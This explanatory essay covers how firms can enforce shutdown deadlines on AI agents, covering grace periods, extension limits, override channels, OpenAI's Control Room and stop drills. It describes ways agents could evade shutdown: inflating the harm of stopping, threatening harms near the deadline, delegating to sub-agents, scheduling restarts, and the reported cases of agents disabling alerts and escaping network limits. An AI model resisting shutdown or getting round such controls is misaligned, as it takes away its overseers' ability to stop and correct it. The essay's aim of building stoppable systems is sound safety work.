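Limiting the length of each unsafe interval does not limit the total delay, because another interval can always follow. The payment firm can limit the total by setting a deadline, counted from the stop request, after which the agent may no longer delay even if it judges that stopping is unsafe. With a ten-minute deadline, an agent that receives a stop request at 14:03 has until 14:13. If it reaches a safe point at 14:10, it stops then, and if it is still running at 14:13, the firm shuts it down.

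### Why nobody can catch an agent breaking "stop eventually"

Without a deadline, the agent's only duty is to stop eventually. An agent still running three weeks or even three years after the shutdown request has not broken that rule, because it may still stop later. Even with a complete log of everything the agent did, an operator could never identify a point at which it broke the rule.

Computer scientists have described this difficulty precisely. Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties from liveness properties in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program halts, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such runs.

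A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. ("Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing need not harm anyone.) If a run σ breaks the property, there is a point i by which the damage is done:

for every continuation β, the first i states of σ followed by β also break the property.

A liveness property requires that some good thing happens eventually. Whatever finite stretch α the program has run so far, the good thing can still happen:

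for every α there is a continuation β such that α followed by β has the property.

Alpern and Schneider add a line from Cicero in a footnote, "While there's life there's hope."

"Every stop request is eventually followed by a stop" is a liveness property, of a type called "leads-to". "The agent never runs for more than ten minutes after a stop request" is a safety property. An agent that is still running one second past the ten minutes has broken it, and nothing it does later can change that.

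Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines one safety property and one liveness property. For permission to delay, the safety property is that the agent never stops before a safe point, and the liveness property is that it eventually stops. The operator can therefore prove that an agent stopped too early, but never that it will fail to stop. If the operator retrains its agents only on violations it can prove, it will correct early stops but not endless delays, which pushes the agents towards waiting longer.

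People can prove in advance that a program will eventually stop by finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall for ever. For the database agent, this could be the number of records left to copy in the current batch. The proof fails if the agent can add records to the batch, and a more open-ended task may have no such quantity. A deadline limits the delay without any knowledge of how the agent's task ends. The firm still has to choose a sensible length, because a deadline of a year would also be a safety property but would be useless to the operator.

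### How long to wait

Each further minute of delay makes it more likely that an agent will never stop, although the firm cannot prove this from a log. The firm can use this rising probability to calculate a deadline. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose each minute of delay costs r, and a forced stop during an unsafe interval costs L. If the agent has a chance h of reaching a safe point in the next minute, waiting for that minute costs r and saves L with probability h. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

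h > r / L.

With r at 1 and L at 100, the operator should wait while the chance is above 1% a minute.

Suppose that honest delays last ten minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution. An honest agent then has about a 10% chance of reaching a safe point in any given minute, however long it has already taken. Suppose also that 5% of agents never reach a safe point, because they are mistaken or are exploiting the permission. The operator cannot tell the two groups apart, but as honest agents stop, the others make up a growing share of those still delaying.

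| Minutes since the request | Agents still running that will never become safe | Chance of a safe point in the next minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 13% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 28% | 7.2% |
| 30 | 51% | 4.9% |
| 40 | 74% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 89% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 96% | 0.4% |

The chance falls to 1% when only a tenth of the agents still running are honest. If m is the average honest delay and q is the share of agents that never become safe, this happens at

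D = m · ln[ ((1 − q) / q) · (L / rm − 1) ].

Here D is 10 × ln(19 × 9), or about 51 minutes. If half of all agents never become safe, D falls to about 22 minutes.

A deadline must be much longer than the average delay to avoid interrupting many honest agents. When delays average ten minutes, a 22-minute deadline would interrupt one honest agent in nine, while a 51-minute deadline would interrupt only about one in 170.

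The firm does not need to know these figures exactly. If 5% of agents never become safe, the firm's average cost per request is about 17.6 with a 51-minute deadline and about 18.1 with a deadline of 40 or 70 minutes. A deadline that is much too short raises the cost more than one that is much too long. The average cost is about 27 with a 20-minute deadline and 19 with a 90-minute one.

The deadline also doesn't depend on whether the agents that never become safe to stop are telling the truth. Stopping an agent that falsely reports danger may do no harm, while stopping one that has made the danger real causes a loss of L. In both cases the harm is the same at 20 minutes as at 50, so the only reason to wait is that the agent may be honest and nearly finished.

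The exponential distribution suits tasks with no obvious maximum length. If the firm knows more about how long a task can take, it can often set a better deadline. In the original database move, every batch ends within ten minutes, so an honest agent never needs a longer delay. An agent still running after 11 minutes is very probably dishonest, unless the server is slow. The firm can therefore set the deadline soon after ten minutes.

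The deadline should also depend on the reason for the shutdown request. If someone may have stolen the agent's passwords, each minute of delay could do 5 units of harm instead of 1, which shortens the deadline from 51 minutes to 29. At 9.5 units a minute or more, the agent should get no extra time. The operator could therefore choose between a routine request and an urgent one, each with a preset deadline, so that she would not have to do the calculation during an emergency.

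### Why the agent must not influence the figures

An agent can extend its own deadline if it can make stopping more harmful. In the 5% case, raising L from 100 to 1,000 moves the deadline from 51 minutes to about 75. The unbroken three-hour run might have this effect, because interrupting it would leave many more accounts in disorder than interrupting a batch would.

Under the formula, increasing the harm is at least an inefficient way to gain time, because each tenfold increase adds only about 23 minutes. But an agent that could double the harm every seven minutes could delay shutdown for as long as it kept doing so.

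The firm should therefore fix the deadline L before the agent chooses its plan, so that the agent can't affect it. If the agent then proposes a plan that would be more harmful to interrupt, the firm can reject it. Lengthening the deadline to suit the plan would reward the agent for choosing it.

Agents can also influence the average honest delay. Suppose the firm recalculates its deadline every month from past delays, and agents have learned to stop more slowly than they need to. If the recorded average doubles to 20 minutes, the new deadline is about 87 minutes, which allows even longer delays the next month. The firm can avoid this by basing the deadline on how long a simple script takes to do the same work, or on how soon an external checker finds the first safe point.

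A deadline fixed in advance can be hard to keep. Suppose that by the 51st minute the agent has raised L to 1,000. An operator who repeats the calculation will find that she should wait until the 75th minute, and by then L may have risen again. Each decision to wait is reasonable given the harm she faces at the time, but if this continues she may never enforce the deadline. The firm can prevent this by making the deadline take effect automatically unless someone actively decides to extend it.

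### Grace periods in existing systems

Operating systems have limited shutdown delays this way for decades. On Unix-like systems such as Linux, an operator can ask a program to terminate by sending it the signal SIGTERM. The program can then save its data and close its files, or it can ignore the signal. A second signal, SIGKILL, ends the program immediately, and the program cannot catch or block it. The usual practice is to send SIGTERM, wait for a fixed time, and then send SIGKILL.

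Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers, does this automatically. According to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*, the wait between the two signals, called the grace period, is 30 seconds by default. A program that finishes sooner can exit at once, and its owner can set a longer period in the program's configuration if it usually needs more time. The owner can also specify a clean-up procedure for Kubernetes to run before the shutdown. The grace period keeps running during that procedure, so a slow clean-up cannot postpone the shutdown. According to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*, the system sends SIGKILL to every process still running when the grace period expires.

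The program's assessment of whether it is safe to stop can change how it uses its 30 seconds, but not the deadline. This is reasonable for software whose designers know that a power cut could end it at any time and have protected its data with transactions or similar methods.

Motor drives can apply a time limit to the category 1 stop described earlier, in which a machine comes to a controlled halt before it loses power. The drive starts braking, and a timer cuts the power after, say, three seconds, even if the motor is still turning. Engineers set the limit by measuring how long the heaviest load takes to stop. A timer alone doesn't detect brake failure, so a motor that keeps turning at full speed still has power for the full three seconds. A drive that also monitored speed could cut the power as soon as the motor failed to slow down. The payment firm could likewise end a delay early if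 its own checks showed that the number of uncopied records had stopped falling.

The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) required a shutdown timer that starts when the work begins, whereas a grace period starts when someone sends a stop request. In OpenAI's example of booking a trip to London, the model has 24 hours to complete every reservation. If an operator sent a stop request after one hour and the model misused a permission to delay, it could keep running for 23 more hours. But the timer would also stop a model that never received a stop request, which a grace period cannot do.

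The rule made no exception for intervals when stopping was unsafe. When the time was up, the model had to stop, even if it had booked the flights and was halfway through paying for the hotel. It could ask for a larger scope if it saw it would not finish. Developers and users could not switch the rule off.

The timer was still an instruction to the model, so OpenAI's platform would have to enforce it for the deadline to hold regardless of the model's judgment. It is unclear whether the rule still applies, because Clubic's account of the October 2026 version includes the 24-hour limit on the London trip but does not mention a timer for every task.

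### Who may extend a deadline

Some legitimate delays will run past any deadline, so most systems allow extensions. But an agent that can extend its own deadline without limit effectively has no deadline.

The Linux program systemd, which starts and stops background services on many computers, gives those services a similar permission to delay shutdown. A service normally has a fixed time to shut down, but it can ask for more by sending a message named EXTEND_TIMEOUT_USEC. According to Debian's copy of the manual, the message specifies a period within which the service must send another one. In *core*, the note that accompanied the feature, Black wrote that a service can continue past its limit as long as it keeps sending messages in time. He gave no limit on the number of extensions or their total length.

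In CentOS's *testsuite fail stop.service*, a test file for the feature, a service has ten seconds to stop. It requests five more seconds at the start and again after seven seconds, which allows it to run until the twelfth second. Its next request isn't due until the fourteenth, so systemd stops waiting at the twelfth. If the service had sent a request every four seconds, it could have kept running.

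This design makes sense for ordinary services. A program that has crashed or frozen will usually fail to send the next message, while one that is still writing data to disk can get the time it needs. But the messages do not help distinguish an honest agent from one that is exploiting its permission, because both are working and can send them. The unlimited extensions turn "stop within ten seconds" into "stop eventually" again, in Alpern and Schneider's terms.

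To justify an extension, a request would have to contain evidence that is more likely if the agent is honest. By the earlier calculation, the odds at the 51-minute deadline are nine to one that an agent still running will never become safe. Suppose the operator then learns something that is ten times as likely if the agent is honest, such as a server log that shows steady copying and only 2,000 records left. The odds become ten to nine in favour of honesty. This justifies an extension of up to 23 minutes, after which the odds are back to where they were at the deadline. A message that both kinds of agent would send leaves the odds unchanged and justifies no extension.

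Someone other than the agent should assess that evidence. In Microsoft's dev boxes, which are cloud computers for programmers, the person using the machine is notified about 30 minutes before a scheduled shutdown and can delay it, for example by an hour, or skip it. The programs running on the machine have no role in that decision. But an agent that controls the screen might be able to click the delay button itself, so the firm would need to require an approval that the agent cannot give.

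Requiring a human to approve each extension does not restore the deadline if she can grant any number of them, since she may come to approve them out of habit. The firm could limit the number. With a ten-minute deadline and at most three five-minute extensions, no permitted delay can last longer than 25 minutes, so the operator can again detect a violation. The firm could instead make each extension half as long as the previous one. Extensions of 5, 2.5, 1.25 minutes and so on never add up to more than ten minutes, however many she grants.

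Another option is to make each extension harder to obtain. The operator could approve the first on her own, the second could require a database engineer who has looked at the servers, and the third could require the head of operations. Suppose an unjustified request has a 90% chance of success when the operator decides alone. If she decided every request and her habits never changed, an exploiting agent would get nine extensions on average. If the chance instead fell to 60%, 30% and 10% over the next three requests, and no more were allowed, the average would be about 1.6.

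These steps also make justified extensions harder to get. The head of operations may be asleep, and an honest agent may lose its batch because nobody answered its request in time. The firm has to decide in advance what happens when an approver doesn't reply. Normally the deadline should stand, because otherwise an agent would gain time whenever its request reached nobody. The firm can make this less harsh by having the agent ask as soon as it can tell that it will be late.

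### When the deadline causes the harm

The most serious objection to deadlines is that they sometimes force an honest agent to stop while stopping is still unsafe, which is the harm that permission to delay is meant to prevent. The 51-minute deadline does this to about one honest agent in 170.

The firm accepts this because the 5% of agents that never become safe would otherwise delay shutdown indefinitely. In the example, forced stops on honest agents caused an average harm of about 0.6 per request, compared with 95 if the firm had stopped every honest agent immediately. Greater possible harm justifies a longer deadline, but not an unlimited delay. Even if a forced stop caused a harm of one million, the formula would give a deadline of less than two and a half hours.

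That last figure is uncertain because it assumes that honest delays of more than two hours are as rare as the exponential distribution implies, and a firm would have few records of such delays to check. If one honest delay in 1,000 lasted all day because of a failed server, a deadline of two and a half hours would be too short for a loss of that size. Where a forced stop could kill someone, as with an aircraft in flight, no deadline on stopping the task is acceptable. The deadline would then limit only how long the agent can take to hand over control to a standby.

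For less extreme tasks, the firm can make the forced stop less harmful. It can warn the agent two minutes before the deadline so that an honest agent can undo its batch instead of trying to finish it. It can also set its fallback for unforeseen situations, such as freezing payments on the affected accounts, to start when the deadline passes. Each measure lowers L, which justifies a shorter deadline.

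### Agents that use every minute

An agent with a deadline knows how long it can delay without consequences. If the deadline is 51 minutes, an agent with work left may use all 51. If every agent did this, the average delay would rise from about 12 minutes to 51, and the deadline would work less well than a simple instruction to stop promptly.

The external criterion is the main protection against this. If a separate program ends the delay at the first safe point it detects, the deadline matters only when no safe point appears. The firm should also require the agent to start draining as soon as shutdown is requested, which means finishing work in progress and starting nothing new. Otherwise, an agent with 51 minutes could start and finish several more batches.

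Records of past delays can help identify agents that deliberately delay until close to the time limit. In the example, about four in 1,000 honest delays would end between the 46th and 51st minutes. If the records showed 40 in 1,000, the firm would have good reason to look at what those agents were doing.

Keeping the exact deadline secret would make this behaviour harder, but an honest agent needs to know whether it has time to finish its batch or should undo it. The firm could promise every agent at least ten minutes and choose the real deadline at random from a range above that. An honest agent could then plan to finish or undo its work within the ten minutes, and any agent that kept stalling after that would risk a forced stop at any moment. However, some honest agents whose tasks need slightly more than ten minutes would undo work they could have finished.

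### Threats as the deadline approaches

An agent may also try to deter the firm from enforcing the deadline. Suppose that at 14:50, four minutes before the time limit, the database agent reports that a file of salary payments will go out twice if the firm shuts the agent down. The report may be an honest warning or a lie. It may also be true because the agent set up the double payment, as Davis Lu set up the code that locked out his employer's users.

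Giving in can easily do more harm than refusing. If the threatened harm is 1,000 units and each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm, then after about 17 hours of waiting the firm is worse off than if it had refused, unless something has removed the threat in the meantime. Giving in would also show the agent, and any later agents trained on records of the incident, that threats work.

A deadline that takes effect automatically removes much of an agent's motive to create a danger in order to delay shutdown. An agent that knows it will lose its access at 14:54 regardless gains no time by preparing a disaster for then. The deadline doesn't stop an agent that wants to do harm for its own sake, and it works only if the agent believes the firm won't extend it. Nobody would believe that when the harm is large enough. A firm facing the loss of its entire customer database would extend the deadline,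 and an agent might well predict this.

It is better to limit the possible harm before the work starts, by rejecting plans that would give the agent this much leverage. In every case, the operator should also look for a way to prevent the harm without the agent's help. Here, she could call the bank once and ask it to reject a second salary file, so she would not need to rely on the agent's report.

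### A timer the agent can reach

All of these rules fail if the agent can change the timer, and it may be able to do so without breaking in. Google Cloud's *Idle shutdown* describes a timer that switches off a cloud computer running a notebook, a document that combines text and code, after a period without activity. The period can be set from ten minutes to a day. Printing new output in the notebook counts as activity and resets the timer, so a program that printed one line every nine minutes could keep the computer on indefinitely. This is harmless in a feature meant to save money on forgotten machines, but a deadline for shutting down an agent needs a timer that the agent's activity can't reset.

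The timer should therefore run on a machine that the agent cannot write to, and use that machine's clock. It should start when the operator sends the stop request. If it started when the agent acknowledged the request, the agent could delay the deadline by not replying. Repeating the request should not restart the timer, because each repeat would give the agent more time.

Agents can get around a timer by delegating work, without tampering with the timer itself. Suppose each agent has ten minutes from the moment it learns of a stop request. The database agent could pass its work and the request to a sub-agent in the ninth minute, and the sub-agent could do the same nine minutes later. The deadline has to be tied to the original request, so that a sub-agent created in the ninth minute has one minute left. OpenAI's rule that sub-agents work under the same scope as the model that created them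 has this effect if they also inherit that model's deadline.

An agent could also let the deadline pass and arrange to be restarted. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports an incident described by OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams. A model working as a researcher's assistant read on Slack that an upgrade might shut it down. In its reasoning log, it considered scheduling a job outside its own environment to restart it. It dropped the idea, saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher about the interruption. After it received a missing access key it had asked for, it moved itself to the new environment. Williams did not regard this as misalignment, but thought such planning around shutdown could make other incidents worse. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the account.

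The model's reason for wanting to keep running may have been innocent, since it had noted that its user valued an agent that was always running. But if the deadline only ended the running program, a scheduled restart would still have brought the agent back. To prevent this, the firm has to block the agent's access after the deadline until an authorised person restores it, and check for jobs that the agent scheduled before it stopped.

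## Stop channels that do not need the agent's agreement

A firm can enforce a deadline only if it can stop the agent over the agent's objections. This requires an override channel, which is a way to force a stop without relying on the agent's judgement or cooperation. The firm also needs this channel when asking the agent to stop is pointless, such as when a thief controls the agent or the agent never reads the request.

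Some controls look like override channels but still depend on the agent. For example, a red button on the firm's dashboard may only send the agent a message asking it to stop. The firm can find such a dependence by checking four parts of the channel separately.

| Part of the channel | Depends on the agent | Independent of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers the stop | The agent decides that it should stop | An operator, or a timer on another machine |
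| How the signal travels | A message in the agent's conversation | A connection to the servers that the agent does not use |
| What carries out the stop | The agent runs its own exit command | The servers refuse the agent's password |
| What the decision rests on | The agent's account of the database | The firm's own count of the records |

An agent can have a veto over a stop command even when it has no control over the switch, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose the operator can cut off the database agent with one command. She is about to do so at 14:03 when the agent warns that stopping would corrupt the records. If she holds back whenever she gets such a warning, the command takes effect only when the agent doesn't object. San Francisco gave Terry Childs the same kind of veto when it postponed the power outage at its own data centre.

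The agent's warning against stopping may be true, so the operator shouldn't simply ignore it, but she must be able to decide without it. She needs to know the state of the records, what a forced stop would damage, and who could clean up afterwards. Her own software can show her the records, and the firm can write down the rest when it approves the plan. If the agent then mentions something new, such as a bank waiting for a reply, she might allow two minutes to check with the bank and stop the agent if she can't confirm it. This rule will sometimes override a true warning, and the firm accepts that harm so that the stop channel works when the warning is false.

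On many rocket launches, a safety officer can end the flight using a system that is fully independent of the rocket's guidance computer. The officer follows the rocket with separate tracking equipment. If it strays towards a populated area, the officer sends a radio command to a separate receiver on board, which has its own battery. The receiver then ends the flight, even if the guidance computer calculates that the rocket is on course. The stop destroys the rocket, and the people in charge have accepted that loss before launch.

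A second channel helps only if it doesn't fail together with the first. Tomašev and colleagues argue that layers of defence are robust when their failure modes are largely uncorrelated. A firm that can cut the agent's model output and also revoke its password has two ways to stop it, but if the operator reaches both through the same login page, neither can be used when that page is down.

### Where a stop can act

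An agent is spread over several systems, and a forced stop can act on any of them. Each place leaves something running.

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | New decisions by the model | Commands already issued and jobs already scheduled |
| Tool permissions | New actions through the blocked tools | The model's reasoning, other tools, jobs already started |
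| Credentials | New access to the accounts they open | Work that a server has already accepted |
| Running process | The agent's program on one machine | Sub-agents and jobs on other machines |
| Hardware | Everything on the machine | Everything elsewhere |

None of these stops recalls an email or reverses a payment.

A language model acts on the world through a harness, a program that connects it to files, accounts and tools. The harness determines what actions the agent can take, as Homeland Security News Wire explains. If the firm cuts off the model's output, the harness receives no new instructions, but a script that the agent started at 14:02 keeps copying. If that script handles the whole batch, the records will match at 14:10 without the agent's involvement, but if the model issues every step itself, the batch stays half copied.

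A block on the agent's tools can be more selective. The firm could withdraw the command that starts a batch and leave the one that undoes a batch, so that the agent can still tidy up but can't continue the move. Either a check inside the harness or a gateway between the agent and the servers can do this, and the gateway can also look for odd behaviour such as a sudden rise in requests. Without such a block, the order to stop has little value if, as Homeland Security News Wire points out, the agent can go on using its tools.

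Revoking credentials works even when the firm can't find the machine the agent is running on. A security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. Otherwise, locking out the agent also locks out that person, who may be needed to repair the records. He also suggests credentials that expire automatically. The payment firm could issue a new one for each batch, valid for 12 minutes, which would normally be long enough to finish a ten-minute batch. To stop the move, an operator would refuse to issue the next credential, and the agent would lose access within 12 minutes even if every other stop failed.

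Ending the agent's program from outside can also take time. A Linux program cannot refuse the SIGKILL signal, but the signal has no effect while the program is in uninterruptible sleep. A program enters this state when it waits for a disk or file server to respond, because interrupting the exchange could leave data inconsistent. The wait usually lasts a fraction of a second, but it may never end if the file server has failed. Uninterruptible sleep therefore permits delay with no deadline, and an engineer who runs into it may have to restart the whole machine. Linux's developers later added a killable form of sleep, which a fatal signal does end, but it helps only in the parts of the system where programmers have adopted it.

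Cutting the power is the bluntest way to stop an agent. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in a speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* that AI computers need stop mechanisms built into the hardware. He said safety work in software assumes that operators can pull the plug, and he wanted to make sure they can. His proposals included real-time kill switches for whole clusters of machines. A hardware stop depends on the least software, but it also ends every other job on the machine and gives the agent no chance to finish or undo its work. It does not stop a sub-agent running in another company's data centre.

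A firm with access to several of these places can use them one after another. For the database agent, it could cut the model's output at 14:03, which ends the agent's part in the decision. A simple script could then undo the batch, after which the firm could revoke the agent's credentials at 14:04 and end the program, leaving the power on. This stops the agent at once and keeps the records intact. But if a thief is using the agent's password from elsewhere, the firm has to revoke the credentials first and repair the batch afterwards.

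### OpenAI's Control Room

The most detailed public example of an override channel for AI models is one that OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents it as a central system for tracking the models at work in the company's research and stopping their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation, the job's code obtains an identification number from Control Room.
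2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often, while all the jobs get their output through a few standard routes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a stop applies to every engine and model the job uses and works even when the job's own code is broken.

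The maximum delay of 35 seconds comes from caching, in which the system reuses a recent answer instead of asking again. Suppose a job requests output 100 times a second and the engine reuses each approval for 35 seconds. The engine then checks with Control Room only once every 3,500 requests, but a stop order may take up to 35 seconds to reach it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room does well on the four-part test. The order can come from a researcher or from a monitor, a second model that reviews what the first one does during training. The order goes to Control Room and the engine carries it out, so the agent has no role in sending or obeying it. The information behind the order is harder to protect, because a switch that waits for an alert is independent only if the agent can't alter the alert. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened and switched off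 alerts in an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

Control Room acts on model output, so it has the same limits as any other stop that does. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying job may keep running without receiving more output. The stop also does not reverse what the agent has already done. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and a separate mechanism can take the models that serve the public offline.

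If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, as a chemical plant moves to its safe state when it loses a signal. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule covered research on the most advanced models first, with the rest to follow within days, and that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. Under this rule, every outage stops every agent at once, and a service that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. Researchers can tolerate this because an interrupted experiment mostly loses them time, but a payment firm whose agents were all halfway through a batch could not, unless it had first made their plans safe to interrupt.

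The 35 seconds also exclude the slowest step, which is deciding to stop the agent. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. By OpenAI's account, as Diario TI relates it, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as expected, staff were unsure whether they should stop the run, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The announcement of Control Room does not explicitly link the system to this episode. A faster switch would have fixed the failed automatic stop but not the uncertainty about who should decide.

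OpenAI could let every alarm stop a job without human review, but each false alarm would then interrupt a job that was behaving properly. Suppose one job in 1,000 misbehaves, and the monitor catches 90% of those jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly stop nine and wrongly stop about 100. That may be acceptable if a stop wastes a few hours of computing, but not if it breaks a batch of payments. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published neither independent tests of Control Room nor figures on how often it has stopped jobs or acted on false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge how worthwhile the trade-off is in practice.

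### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents, which suggests that most organisations are far from having a Control Room. Two language models from different companies each classified about 1,400 reports of harm involving AI, under rules Perez had fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 for the analysis. He also examined what was missing in cases where a stop would have been possible but did not happen. For harms to information, the economy or society, it was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, while for physical harms and for agents it was mostly the technical means.

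The result for agents is a fairly strong argument for building override channels, since nobody can use one that doesn't exist. The 80% figure needs more care because two language models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two independent experts. A collection of incidents also leaves out the cases where a stop prevented any harm. Suppose operators face 1,000 dangerous situations, stop the system before it does harm in 600 of them, and stop it too late in another 80. Only 400 situations lead to harm, and 320 of those have no stop. A study of the incidents would correctly report that nobody intervened in 80% of cases, although operators had stopped the system in 68% of the dangerous situations. The true share of dangerous situations in which operators stop the system could be much lower than 68%, but incident reports alone aren't enough to calculate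 it.

Few laws require such a channel. Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, which covered the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, have binding stop requirements. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. IT Brew also reports a Senate proposal from September for an "emergency button". Perez, writing on 4 October, found that Congress had enacted no federal rules on stopping AI. An executive order from June recognises the risks of agents but does not set out who may order a halt.

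Without such rules, people have improvised ways to stop AI systems. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with its own defences, before it knew where the agents came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents. A victim can therefore stop an attack without access to the agent, but this protects only the victim's own systems.

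Perez proposes a legal duty to keep an agent stoppable at each site where someone could halt it, and emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level. This would address the problem that stopping an agent in one place leaves activity running in another. It would also let more people halt an agent, and any of them could do so at a bad moment.

### What an override channel costs

A forced stop may break something, which is why the firm considered letting the agent delay shutdown. The amount of damage depends largely on whether the firm chose a plan that can be stopped safely, like the redesigned database move. The firm therefore needs such a plan as well as an override channel, because it can hardly rely on the override if using it would do too much damage.

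Other people may also depend on what the firm stops. When Anthropic withdrew its models, users with no connection to the government's concern lost them too. If the database agent runs on the same model as the firm's fraud checks, blocking that model altogether would stop both. IT Brew lists disruption to critical services among the main difficulties with a kill switch. The firm can limit this disruption by stopping one job or one identity instead of a shared model. It can also keep a substitute for anything essential, which should not run on the same model. For fraud checks, the substitute might be a short list of fixed rules that holds large or unusual payments until a person reviews them.

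An outsider who could trigger the stop channel could halt the firm's payments. In the experiments with planted requests, some agents obeyed orders from people with no authority to give them. The firm therefore has to confirm who sent each stop order. This check should take place outside the agent, for instance at the server that revokes the password, so that the agent's opinion of the order makes no difference.

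Authentication makes the channel slower and more likely to fail when someone needs it. Suppose each manager has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes. If two particular managers must both approve a stop, the chance that both answer in time is only 81%. If any one of three managers can order it, the chance that at least one answers in time is 99.9%, though it is lower if they tend to be asleep or in meetings at the same time. But if any of the three can act alone, a thief can also order a stop by stealing any one of their passwords.

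The firm can ease this conflict by making the agent easy to pause and hard to restart. Any of the three could order a pause, while a restart would need two of them and a check of the records. A false stop then causes only a short pause, and an impostor who can stop the agent still can't restart it. Similarly, emergency stop buttons on industrial machines override the other controls, and someone has to restart the machine separately after releasing the button. After the June order, Anthropic restored access to its models in stages. It made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the safeguard bypass the government had cited.

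### Reluctance to press the button

Even a simple, safe and clearly marked stop button does not guarantee that anyone will press it. Perez describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside him. A staff member eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The case may be unusual, since research cited by Perez found that bystanders intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But operators of AI agents often lack the permission and expertise to stop them, and the people at the station needed neither to press the button.

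She may also have more to lose. Suppose that leaving a compromised agent running would cost the firm 10,000 and a forced stop costs 500. She should stop the agent if the chance that someone has compromised it is above 5%. Now suppose that she expects blame for an unnecessary stop, and that she minds this as much as a further loss of 1,500. If p is the chance that the agent is compromised, she stops it only when

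10,000p > 500 + 1,500(1 − p),

which means waiting until p is above about 17%. For any risk between 5% and 17%, the firm would want her to press the button and she won't.

The firm can promise not to punish a stop made in good faith, and keep that promise the first time an unnecessary stop turns out to be expensive. It can also decide some cases in advance. For example, if the rule is to pause the agent whenever it tries to open a forbidden connection, the person responsible for stopping it only has to confirm that it tried. In September, OpenAI's staff had an alarm and a person looking at it within minutes, but still lost more than two hours, partly because they were unsure whether to act.

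### Fallback operators and stop drills

After a forced stop, someone still has to complete or undo the batch, release held payments and tell the bank what happened. The firm should name this fallback operator before the agent starts. She needs the written procedure, enough practice to follow it and her own access to both servers. Her access must not run through the agent's account, or the stop will lock her out as well. If the firm has no such person, the agent's warning that only it can finish the job safely will be true, and the agent's operator will be under pressure to leave it running.

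Stop drills test whether these measures work. Homeland Security News Wire recommends giving agents no access to an organisation's systems until they have passed a stand-down drill. The payment firm can make the drill more demanding by checking each place where a stop can act. It should look for scripts that are still copying after it cuts the model's output, and try the password after revoking it. It should time the drill from the alarm until the fallback operator has repaired the records, so that the time includes the decision to stop. The firm should run the more damaging drills on a copy of the database and only a few harmless ones on the real system.

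It takes many drills to prove that a channel is reliable. To be 95% confident that a stop fails less than once in 20 attempts, the firm needs 59 successes in a row, which would take almost five years at one a month. It can test the automatic parts far more often, for example by revoking a temporary password every night. It can't test the people as often, so their drills should focus on the situations in which they are most likely to hesitate. In some drills, the operator should receive a convincing warning that stopping will send out the salaries twice. The warning should sometimes be true and sometimes false, and she should have to find out which from the bank's records before her two minutes are up.
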